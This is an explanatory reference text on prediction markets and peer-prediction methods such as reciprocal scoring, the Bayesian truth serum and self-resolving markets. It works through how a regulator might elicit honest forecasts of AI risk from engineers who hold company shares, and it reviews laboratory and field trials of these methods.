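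Each trade also reveals more when there are more insiders. But if the uninformed traders leave, the insiders have nobody to profit from, and trading stops. A sponsored market is less vulnerable to this because the sponsor pays for the information. The regulator could buy the engineer's knowledge this way without relying on uninformed traders to lose money to her.

A sponsor wouldn't solve the employer's problem. The prosecutors' case against Spagnuolo is based on his duty to Google, which he could breach even if his bets made the price more accurate. A rival can learn about a launch from bets on its date, and a company that fears leaks may show its test results to fewer people, so fewer staff could notice a danger. Bets, like other payments for accuracy, can also tempt insiders to change the outcome.

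The public benefit depends on how early the information arrives. A regulator would gain a lot from learning several months ahead that a model was approaching a dangerous capability, but very little from forty hours' notice of a new browser. The suspicious trades around OpenAI concerned launches and the chief executive's job, not dangerous capabilities.

### Can someone with an outside interest rig the price?

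In the earlier cyberattack example, the regulator would restrict a model if the reported risk reached 20%, and the restriction would cost the engineer $200,000 in share value. Suppose the regulator relies on a sponsored market instead of her answer, again with b at $10,000, and the market price is 30%, which she thinks is right. Pushing the price just below 20% would cost her only $282 on average. The regulator would have to raise b to about $7.1 million to make a single push cost more than $200,000.

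However, anyone who believes the risk is 30% can expect to make $282 by moving the price back, and she would then have to pay again. She could afford to do this about 700 times before the cost exceeded her $200,000, but the easy profits should attract more people to trade against her. Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators to people who trade for reasons unrelated to a contract's value, because both lose money on average to well-informed traders, who therefore have more reason to take part.

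*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this argument mathematically. Other traders know that a manipulator is present but aren't sure what price she is targeting. They adjust for her average target, so it doesn't affect prices. Greater uncertainty about her target lets informed traders earn more, which can make prices more accurate on average.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that manipulators didn't reduce the accuracy of prices in laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter. They also cite an experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami in which the effect of manipulation depended on how closely related the traders' private information was. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would conclude from the price, and those traders did try to move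 it. In other laboratory tests, single-minded and well-funded manipulators stopped prices from conveying useful information.

The optimistic results depend on informed traders who don't share the manipulator's interest. Google had them, because programmers on other projects knew enough to bet against an overconfident team. At an AI company, the colleagues who know that the price should be 30% probably own company shares, as the engineer does, and would also lose money from the restriction, so they may prefer to leave the price at 19%. Outsiders who noticed the fall couldn't easily tell whether it came from manipulation or from a reassuring test result.

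A market that nobody has manipulated can still lose its usefulness if the regulator doesn't trust it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose a policy. Suspecting manipulation led the managers to make worse choices, even when there wasn't any.

### Which AI questions have markets?

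Markets on AI products are now common on Polymarket and Kalshi, with questions such as when a company will release its next model or whose model will lead a public ranking on a given date. These questions suit an exchange because they resolve quickly and anyone can check the answer. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when traders had bet about $319,000 in total, which is less than 1% of the average Anthropic employee's holding.

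Exchanges are much less useful for forecasting dangerous capabilities. Developers often keep secret the tests that show whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help to build a weapon, so an exchange would struggle to settle bets on those capabilities. It could instead take bets on whether a company will announce that it has reached a safety threshold, but the company would control the outcome, and an insider could profit from having read a draft of the announcement without knowing anything about the model.

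Prediction markets are worst suited to forecasting catastrophes, since nobody could collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct. For risks that develop more slowly, traders would have to tie up their money for years.

### Could a company run its own market?

An internal market could avoid some of these problems. The company would permit the trading and could settle bets using confidential test results. Employees could bet, for instance, on whether the company's next model will pass a particular cyberattack test within three months. Koch's market shows that a few dozen people can be enough, and that they will trade without cash prizes, though its questions were about events outside the company.

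The cost would also be modest. If b is $10,000 and the starting price is 50%, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931 per question, or about $347,000 across fifty questions.

Managers may be a bigger obstacle than money. At Google, the markets correctly predicted that the company would keep failing to hire a senior executive. Another executive joked to staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and the company changed its plans and filled the post. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had internal markets shut down or restricted after the markets forecast problems with projects. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson has also pointed out that the companies Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied discontinued their markets. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland,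 2021) mentions that Google later started a new one.

Securities law is another problem. Google decided not to run markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the prices could have become inside information. A market on the automation of AI research would be just as sensitive at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. The company could limit the market to staff who already have access to the relevant results and face restrictions on selling their shares, but this would exclude many people who might correct a bias.

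A regulator would also need the market to have some independence from the company. An outside evaluator such as METR could choose the questions, settle them and pass the prices to the regulator, while hiding individual trades from managers. It could also trade, as could any contractors who have access to the results but own no shares, so that some traders have both the knowledge and the incentive to correct a shared bias. Without such traders, the regulator shouldn't let the price trigger a restriction automatically, because nearly everyone able to correct a low price would benefit from keeping it low.

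With these safeguards, an internal market could give useful early warning of test results due within months. It would be cheap enough to try alongside an ordinary staff survey, and the evaluator could compare their accuracy once the results came in. The market couldn't estimate the chance that the tested capabilities will one day cause a catastrophe, because the evaluator would have no result to settle the bets with.

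## How can forecasters be scored when the outcome will never be checked?

Suppose the regulator asks AI company engineers for the chance that AI will kill at least a billion people before 2100. It can't wait for the outcome before paying them, but it can score their answers right away by comparing them with other people's. Economists call this peer prediction.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 of these methods and advises against using them when someone can check the truth. A proper scoring rule can reward an expert's honesty whatever anyone else does. Under peer prediction, honesty is at best an equilibrium, where it is each expert's best choice if the others are honest too.

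### Paying people to agree

The simplest method rewards people for giving similar answers. The regulator could pair each engineer with a colleague and charge both of them b times the squared gap between their forecasts. If both write 5%, neither is charged. The same is true if both write 0% or 50%, so they can avoid the charge without thinking about the question. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they believe, because agreement is rewarded. The engineers don't need to conspire, since an obvious round number may be enough to coordinate them.

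*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But if two of them know that the third will always do the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

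Paying for agreement also discourages people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players win if they give a photograph the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which species of lynx it is. Likewise, an engineer who has seen an alarming test result would leave it out of her forecast if she thought her partner hadn't seen it.

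### Predicting someone else's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how to reward people for answering honestly even when they expect most others to answer differently. Its example concerns product reviews, but the same figures work for safety tests. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and several testers examine it separately. Each tester gets a clean result 85% of the time if the model is safe and 45% of the time if it is dangerous. Otherwise, the tester sees a warning sign.

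1. A tester who sees a warning sign should conclude that the model is about 79% likely to be dangerous.
2. Even so, there is a 54% chance that the next tester will get a clean result. If the regulator paid for matching answers, she would do better to hide the warning.
3. Under peer prediction, the regulator uses her report to forecast the other tester's report. If she reports a warning, the forecast is a 54% chance of a clean report. If she reports a clean result, it is 71%.
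4. The regulator applies the logarithmic score to this forecast once the other tester has reported. Reporting the warning earns her an average of −0.69 points, and hiding it earns −0.75.

The tester therefore earns more by being honest, even though the other tester will probably disagree with her. The regulator can add a fixed fee to make the payments positive. The tester doesn't have to do these calculations herself, as long as she trusts the regulator to do them properly.

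However, the regulator has to know how often safe and dangerous models produce each result, and the testers have to accept its figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. That might work for a test that evaluators have run on hundreds of models, but there are no records of how worried engineers were before AI catastrophes.

The method doesn't rule out uninformative equilibria either. If every tester always reports a clean result, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34. Honest testers average about −0.63, so they would all score higher if they all ignored the tests and reported clean results.

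### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the regulator to know any probabilities in advance. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the regulator asks 1,000 AI company employees whether they put the chance of the billion-death catastrophe above 10%. If 30% of them answer yes and the average prediction was 20%, yes earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and no earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

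Each person also receives a score for her prediction, which is the sum over all the answers of

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share).

A perfect prediction scores zero. Someone who predicted 20% in this case scores 0.30 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80/0.70) = −0.03.

The method works because people can treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An engineer who believes the answer is yes will tend to expect more yes answers than a colleague who believes it is no. The average prediction includes that colleague's, so she expects it to underestimate the share of yes answers, and therefore expects yes to pay better. Her colleague reasons the same way about no. Prelec's proof requires a large group of people who would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence.

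This score can also reward uncommon knowledge. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the example of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. People who know this can also predict that most others will say Florida, so Maine is likely to be a more common answer than respondents predict on average. On a question about catastrophe, though, the regulator would learn only how many employees sincerely think the risk is above 10%, and they could all be wrong.

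The scoring is also hard to explain. Lehmann considers this a problem with most peer prediction methods, because a payment can't motivate people who don't understand how their answers affect it.

Asking many similar questions makes it easier to detect agreement that doesn't depend on the evidence. Suppose two testers each read the same 200 transcripts of a model's behaviour and flag the dangerous ones. The regulator can score them by how often they agree about the same transcript, minus how often one tester's answer about a transcript matches the other's answer about a different one. If both testers flag everything, both rates are 100% and they score zero. If each flags 30% of the transcripts and they agree on 80% of them, chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%, so they score 22 points. This method doesn't help with a single question about the year 2100. It can also reward a shared shortcut.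 In Kong and Schoenebeck's example of students grading each other's essays, those who check only the grammar may agree more often than those who judge the content.

### A market that settles on its own last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market for single questions whose outcomes nobody can check. It uses Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays people for improving on the current forecast.

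1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If this is 2%, the market lasts for an average of 50 forecasts.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. In the earlier example, the engineer raised the forecast from 20% to 40% and stood to gain $6,931 or lose $2,877. If the last forecast here is 35%, she receives 0.35 × 6,931 − 0.65 × 2,877 = $556.
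4. The last few forecasters, perhaps ten of them, receive a flat fee instead.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast, so she should know more than anyone before her. If the others are honest, the engineer can't predict whether later evidence will move the forecast above or below her own belief. The engineer's belief is therefore her best guess of the last forecast, and reporting it earns her the most on average.

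The flat fees are necessary because a forecaster near the end could otherwise raise her score by misleading the last one. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose private evidence leads her to believe either 49% or 99%, followed by a final forecaster who knows almost nothing. If she believes 49% and says so, she scores −0.69. If she claims 99%, the final forecaster believes her and also says about 99%, which raises her score to about −0.06. Lying no longer raises her score once enough forecasters with their own evidence come between her and the end.

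The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much more the engineer knows than they do. If everyone has one clue that is right 60% of the time, the researchers' formula requires at least six later forecasters to guarantee her honesty. If her clue is right 99% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time, it requires more than 430. The market is therefore least practical when one insider knows far more than the other forecasters.

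The proof also assumes a common prior, which means that forecasters with the same evidence would give the same probability. This is probably false for the regulator's question, because AI researchers who have read the same papers still disagree widely about catastrophe. The proof further assumes that people's evidence is conditionally independent, which means that once you know the true answer, you can't learn anything more about one person's evidence from another's. Fifty engineers who have all read the same internal memo don't meet this condition, and they may have little independent evidence with which to correct a false report.

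Uninformative equilibria still exist in this market, but they pay badly. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody improves on it and the scored forecasters earn nothing. Using the last forecast as the standard helps keep these payoffs low. Scoring each person against the forecaster a fixed number of places later would allow faster payment, but if that number is even, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited sums.

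### Settling a market with evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling questions with evidence that the traders supply. Its main example is a market for forecasting which AI model is best at a particular task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Traders can change the forecast, submit evidence or do both.

The market pays traders for evidence by lowering b, the dollar amount that scales their payments, as good evidence accumulates. A trader receives the new b times the logarithm of the probability she gave the winning answer, minus the old b times the logarithm of the probability the previous forecast gave it. Suppose the forecast for yes is 40%, and a trader keeps it there but submits a test result that lowers b from $10,000 to $9,800. She earns 200 × −ln 0.40 = $183 if yes wins and 200 × −ln 0.60 = $102 if no wins.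 She makes money either way, and the same evidence would earn her more on average if the forecast were closer to 50%.

The market closes after it has collected a set number of items. A lottery then picks the winning answer, with better odds for the answer that has more support. If 60 of 100 items support yes and the other 40 support no, the chance that yes wins is

e^(0.6/τ) / (e^(0.6/τ) + e^(0.4/τ)),

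where a higher τ makes the result more random. With τ at 0.1 the chance is 88%, and with τ at 1 it is 55%.

The randomness limits what a trader can achieve by withholding evidence. If she holds 10 of the 100 items and τ is 1, she can change the chance that yes wins by at most 5 percentage points. But the sponsor can then learn little from the market forecast about which way the evidence points. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can read the evidence and draw its own conclusion.

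The proposal also uses a large language model to check that the evidence is genuine. Traders can challenge its decisions by submitting a written argument and putting up money, which they lose if the model rejects the argument. Hossain and colleagues decided against peer prediction for these checks because the people checking might also have bets in the market.

Evidence markets suit comparisons between AI models better than forecasts of catastrophe. If a model appears harmless in 90 of 100 tests, it doesn't follow that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Traders would also be forecasting the lottery rather than the event. Because everyone can see the evidence, an engineer would need her employer's permission to submit confidential test results.

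### What if all the experts own the same shares?

The proofs behind these methods assume that people care only about the payments. Lehmann notes that people who also care about the decision need different mechanisms. The problem is worse if the experts all want the same decision, because each expert's report then helps determine what the others earn.

Miller and colleagues suggest overcoming a conflict of interest with larger payments. If hiding a warning were worth $200,000 to a tester, the regulator would have to pay roughly $3 million per point to make honesty more profitable. But this works only if the other tester is honest. If the other tester owns the same shares and always reports a clean result, hiding the warning scores −0.34 and reporting it scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Larger payments then increase the incentive to hide the warning.

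The Bayesian truth serum can fail in the same way. In the survey of 1,000 employees, suppose half of those who believe yes answer no to protect their shares, while the average prediction stays at 20%. Only 15% now answer yes, so a yes answer earns ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 and a no answer earns ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06, which means employees who honestly answer yes lose money. If everyone foresaw the concealment, the predictions would fall too and the penalty might disappear, but the regulator would still get a misleading result.

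A self-resolving market is also easier to manipulate than an ordinary one. In the earlier example, cutting the forecast from 30% to just below 20% cost the engineer $282 on average. If later forecasters own the same shares and leave the forecast there, a self-resolving market pays her about $257 for the cut. The last forecasters have even less reason to be honest, since they receive a flat fee whatever they write.

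Evidence markets are harder to push to a false answer if the checks on evidence work, but traders can still withhold evidence. The 5-point limit applies to one person with a tenth of the evidence. Ten colleagues who together hold all of it could submit only the reassuring results.

### How a shared stake cancels the agreement payment

A short calculation shows why paying more doesn't help. It starts from Karger and colleagues' model of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate, skilled group. For simplicity, the model uses the average instead of the median. Leaving out the cost of effort, each forecaster chooses the forecast f that maximises

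−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)².

Here θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the agreement payment.

The forecasters in that model have no stake in the decision. The following extension is this reference's own and doesn't appear in their paper. It adds a gain or loss that depends on the forecast, so that each expert maximises

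−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² + 2λf.

Raising the forecast by one point is worth 2λ to her, so λ is negative for an engineer who wants to avoid regulation. To keep the algebra short, θ now stands for a best estimate that all the experts share.

1. At her best forecast, a small change in either direction gains her nothing. This gives α(f − θ) + π(f − f̄) = λ.
2. If the regulator scores experts with the same λ against each other, they all choose the same forecast. Then f equals f̄, the agreement term is zero, and f = θ + λ/α. The error is λ/α, however large π is.
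3. If the regulator scores them against an honest panel with no stake, f̄ equals θ and f = θ + λ/(α + π). The error is λ/(α + π), which shrinks as π grows.

When experts have the same stake, paying them to agree with each other does not affect the error, because they can all shade their forecasts by the same amount and still agree perfectly. Only their concern for being right limits the error, which doubles if they care half as much.

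### Choosing the reference forecasters

The regulator should therefore score engineers against a panel of reference forecasters who don't share their stake. That rules out people who own AI shares or hope to work for an AI company, as well as people with the opposite stake, such as investors who have bet against the industry. If π is very large, the engineers will copy the panel's errors too, so a biased panel would just replace the engineers' bias with its own.

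Adding a few independent forecasters to a panel of shareholders will have little effect if the regulator uses the median, because the shareholders will still be the majority and control it. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing forecasters with strong records on questions that did resolve. They also recommend keeping each team's members anonymous, since two friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance.

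Payments should also run in only one direction. In the full version of reciprocal scoring, two groups predict each other's forecasts. If one group owns shares and the other doesn't, the second group then has a reason to move towards the first group's biased answers. With the same α for both groups, the shareholders' error under this arrangement is

λ(α + π) / [α(α + 2π)],

which never falls below half of λ/α.

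In the table, everyone's best estimate is 40%, α is 1 and λ is −10, with forecasts measured in percentage points.

| Agreement payment π | Engineers' forecast, scored against each other | Engineers' forecast, scored against an honest panel | Engineers' and panel's forecasts, scored against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% and 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 33.3% and 36.7% |
| 9 | 30% | 39% | 34.7% and 35.3% |
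| 99 | 30% | 39.9% | 35% and 35% |

In the last column, a large payment brings insiders and outsiders into almost perfect agreement on an answer that is 5 points too low. A regulator who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would be wrong. The regulator would do better to pay the panel a flat fee, or to reward its members for accuracy on other questions that will resolve soon.

### When the panel knows less than the engineer

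The calculation assumes that the panel's best estimate is as good as the engineers', which is unlikely if the panel consists of outsiders. Suppose the engineer has seen confidential results and believes the chance is 40%, while the panel hasn't seen them and says 15%. With α at 1 and λ at −10, and no agreement payment, she writes 30%. With π at 9, she writes

(40 + 9 × 15 − 10) / 10 = 16.5%.

Her shares now lower the forecast by only 1 point, but the payment lowers it by another 22.5 points because the regulator has paid her to suppress what she knows. A smaller payment would leave more of her knowledge in the forecast, but also more of her bias, because π reduces the influence of both in the same proportion.

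Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may ignore information that they think the other group lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. They suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But even a large team of outsiders has almost no chance of finding confidential test results.

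Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for knowledge that is harder to get. They assume that experts can predict what less informed people will say, just as someone who knows that the answer to a geography question is Maine can predict that others will say Florida. The engineer could therefore report her own forecast and the one she expects from outsiders, and earn more for the part that outsiders couldn't have supplied. But without an outcome, the regulator can check that part only against the reports of other insiders, who probably own the same shares.

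A more promising option is to give the panel the evidence before it forecasts. The panel could include outside evaluators with access to the company's internal results, or engineers could explain their reasons to it under a confidentiality agreement. An engineer would then expect the panel's forecast to reflect her evidence, so she would have less reason to leave it out of her own. She could still show the panel only the reassuring results, so its members would need the right to ask for the rest.

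## Has scoring forecasters against each other worked in trials?

Peer scoring has done fairly well in trials where participants had no stake, or where honesty paid more than lying. In other trials, participants learned to game the payments, or the researchers couldn't show that the payments made any difference. Most participants were students, online workers or academics, and few stood to gain more than several dollars from a false answer.

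### Online forecasters scored against a skilled panel

Karger and colleagues ran the most direct test of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to those of a separate, skilled group. In early June 2021, they asked online recruits ten questions about June 30, such as the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave a best guess and four other figures that marked out a likely range.

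The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. Everyone earned $5, and five people in each group could win $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The last group had no incentive to be accurate, because a random draw decided its winners.

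The table shows squared errors on a scale where zero is the average error in the random-draw group, and lower is better. The medians are all below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised that average.

| What decided the prizes | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five figures | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
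| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

On best guesses, both accuracy prizes clearly produced better results than the random draw, and the small difference between the two prizes could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters did much better, at −0.87.

Prizes for matching outcomes had a clearer advantage when the researchers counted all five figures. But that measure sums each figure's squared distance from the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges even when the forecaster is very unsure. The group scored on outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which may explain part of its lead.

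The trial also doesn't prove that the two prizes work equally well. Measured by each group's average best-guess error instead of its median, outcome prizes improved on the random draw by 0.18 and panel prizes by 0.12. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.19, which would cancel the whole benefit of scoring against the panel.

The panel was also an unusually good substitute for the truth. The instructions told participants that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters themselves competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may have trusted the panel much more than their own judgement, and might behave differently if they had to predict the forecasts of people no more skilled than themselves.

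The regulator's problem is harder than the one in this trial. These participants had no stake in the oil price or the number of earthquakes, and every question resolved within weeks. Private knowledge hardly mattered, because each question came with a link to past data that the panel could also find. The $100 prizes averaged about $1.17 per person, so the trial can't show whether peer scoring would influence someone with $44 million in shares.

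Researchers could test some of this cheaply by paying randomly chosen participants extra for a high group forecast and giving others useful information that the rest of the panel lacks. Using questions that resolve within weeks, they could then measure how much bias the scoring removed and how much private knowledge it suppressed.

### Ranking pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues' second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could check. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and then how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as closing schools or requiring masks. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

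The teams worked separately for two weeks but ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the largest effect from a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to have almost no effect in 2020.

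The researchers compared this ranking with later studies of real policies. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But they ranked the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones. That may be right, but if differences in definition can explain the misses, the matches are also weaker evidence that the forecasters were accurate.

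The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000. The typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by September 29. The policy ranking could still be right, because someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know what would slow it. But the teams' agreement didn't mean that their forecasts were accurate.

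### How forecasters can game the method

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which reciprocal scoring could go wrong:

- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias.
- They may leave out information that they think the other group lacks.
- They may make little effort.
- They may agree on answers with a friend in the other group.

An anonymous survey after the pandemic study suggests that some of this happened. Of the 19 people who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, but only by about 15% on average. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

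To discourage laziness, the researchers suggest requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions and having outside judges rate the reasoning. Using more than two teams would make it harder for friends to coordinate. But the four problems don't include a shared wish to influence the policy, which is the regulator's main worry about a panel of shareholders.

### Psychologists admitting to bad research

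Some trials of the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict, involved participants with a reason to lie. The trial closest to the regulator's problem is a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the inventor of the truth serum. The researchers asked 2,155 psychologists at American universities whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices.

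The survey was anonymous, so the researchers donated to charity instead of paying the participants. They told one group that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation, and used truth serum scores to set the amounts. They told the comparison group only that they would donate. The table shows how many people in each group admitted to some of the practices.

| Practice | No truth incentive | Truth serum |
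|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of what a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected result | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for early stopping and false claims of prediction are large enough to be convincing once we allow for the ten comparisons. Across all the practices except falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Few people would falsely confess to misconduct, so the extra admissions probably mean the incentive made people a little more honest. But we can't tell how much people still hid. If 5% had really falsified data, about two thirds of them would have denied it even with the incentive.

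Lehmann objects that the survey also asked participants how many offenders would admit what they had done. The researchers evidently expected some people to lie, which undermines the truth serum's reward for honesty. A later replication found similar results.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) argue in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* that the survey overestimated how common these practices are. They asked German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and how often they had repeated it, and arrived at much lower estimates. This criticism bears on how common the practices are in psychology, but it doesn't explain why the group with the incentive admitted to more.

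A psychologist who confesses anonymously also has much less to lose than an engineer who forecasts honestly, and the psychologist knows whether the confession is true.

### Can the truth serum outweigh a payment for lying?

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested this by paying people to exaggerate. They showed participants a list of names and terms, a third of which were made up, and asked which ones they recognised. The first experiment paid some participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, and the second paid 25 cents. Some also earned money according to their truth serum scores.

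| Extra payment for | Made-up items claimed, first experiment (133 people) | Made-up items claimed, second experiment (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Claiming to recognise items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum score | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum removed nearly all the exaggeration that the other payment had caused. It also reduced exaggeration more than a signed oath did. In a later experiment, 70 people each earned 15 cents for every item they claimed. Those who had sworn to tell the truth claimed 52% of the made-up items, while those who received truth serum payments claimed 21%.

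However, Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to know everything could gain about $4.17, while the reward for truthfulness was worth about $8.33 on average. They warn that this reward has to exceed whatever people gain by lying. At the same ratio, an engineer who could save $200,000 by misleading the regulator would need an expected reward of about $400,000. Weaver and Prelec also doubt that even large rewards would correct unconscious bias in people's answers.

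The first experiment also supports the theoretical worry about experts who share a stake. The researchers calculated truth serum scores for the people they had paid only to exaggerate. In that group, claiming to know a made-up item would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for honestly denying it, so the truth serum would have rewarded the lie. In the group with both payments, the same false claim scored −0.93.

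Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found a weaker effect in a much larger trial. They asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The workers reported 43% tails without the truth serum and 47% with it, so a little over half of the apparent dishonesty disappeared. Some people still lied even though the bonus for a truth serum score in the top third was 50 cents, ten times the most anyone could earn by reporting heads.

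### When peer payments make answers worse

*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. According to Lehmann's account, participants repeatedly received one of two private signals and were asked to report it. The researchers showed them how much each combination of reports would pay, and participants soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group that received a fixed payment whatever it reported was more truthful.

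Lehmann notes that this game was unusually easy to exploit, because it was simple and people played many rounds. Answering honestly also took no effort, which favoured the fixed payment. When forecasting requires hours of research, people on a fixed payment may not bother. Still, a regulator that questioned the same engineers every month would give them a similar chance to learn what their colleagues report, and they could also talk to each other between rounds.

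Markets that settle on their own prices have had mixed results. In one trial that Lehmann describes, they were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But many participants failed a test on the rules, so they may have traded as if they were in an ordinary market. In a smaller trial with 78 people, such markets were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions even the ordinary market did about as well as guessing.

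### Attempts to test long-range forecasts

Lehmann is particularly critical of two studies that tried to extend these methods to long-range forecasting. In the first, Debmalya Mandal and colleagues found that a mixture of peer and outcome scoring kept people more engaged, and suggested that it would therefore work best for distant events, but they hadn't tested any. The average forecasts in every group were worse than random guesses. The researchers also scored participants against old forecasts from a tournament that had rewarded accuracy, so the participants weren't playing against each other.

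The other study used the truth serum to reward experts for forecasting energy prices. The scores made little sense. Experts forecasting oil prices in Australia scored well if they predicted a rise of 11% to 25%, or of more than 50%, but lost points if they predicted anything in between. The researchers described the short-term forecasts as accurate but reported no measure of error.

Other researchers take old forecasts, calculate peer scores for them, and check whether the forecasters with the best peer scores were also the most accurate. Peer scores can help identify skilled forecasters before their questions resolve. But these studies don't show that paying people for their peer scores makes them honest, because the forecasters were working under different incentives.

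### Do people understand the payment or just believe the claim?

Most truth serum trials don't explain the scoring formula to participants and just tell them that honesty pays best. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". He concludes that it makes answers more accurate, but that these trials can't show whether the scoring itself has any effect.

Frank and colleagues ran an experiment with dice in which workers earned more for reporting higher rolls. They tried to separate the effect of hearing that an algorithm would measure honesty from the effect of seeing its scores. One group only heard about the algorithm, while another also saw the current score for each answer. Both groups were more honest than people who heard nothing about an algorithm, but seeing the scores made no clear difference.

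Vague claims that honesty pays may also work less well on experienced people. When students voted on whether to donate to a public good, 40% said yes if the vote was real and 81% if it was hypothetical. Telling them that honesty would pay reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, but Lehmann reports that the effect appeared only among women and inexperienced participants. In a similar experiment by Weaver and Prelec, the truth serum reduced hypothetical support from 76% to 47%, close to the 44% in a real vote.

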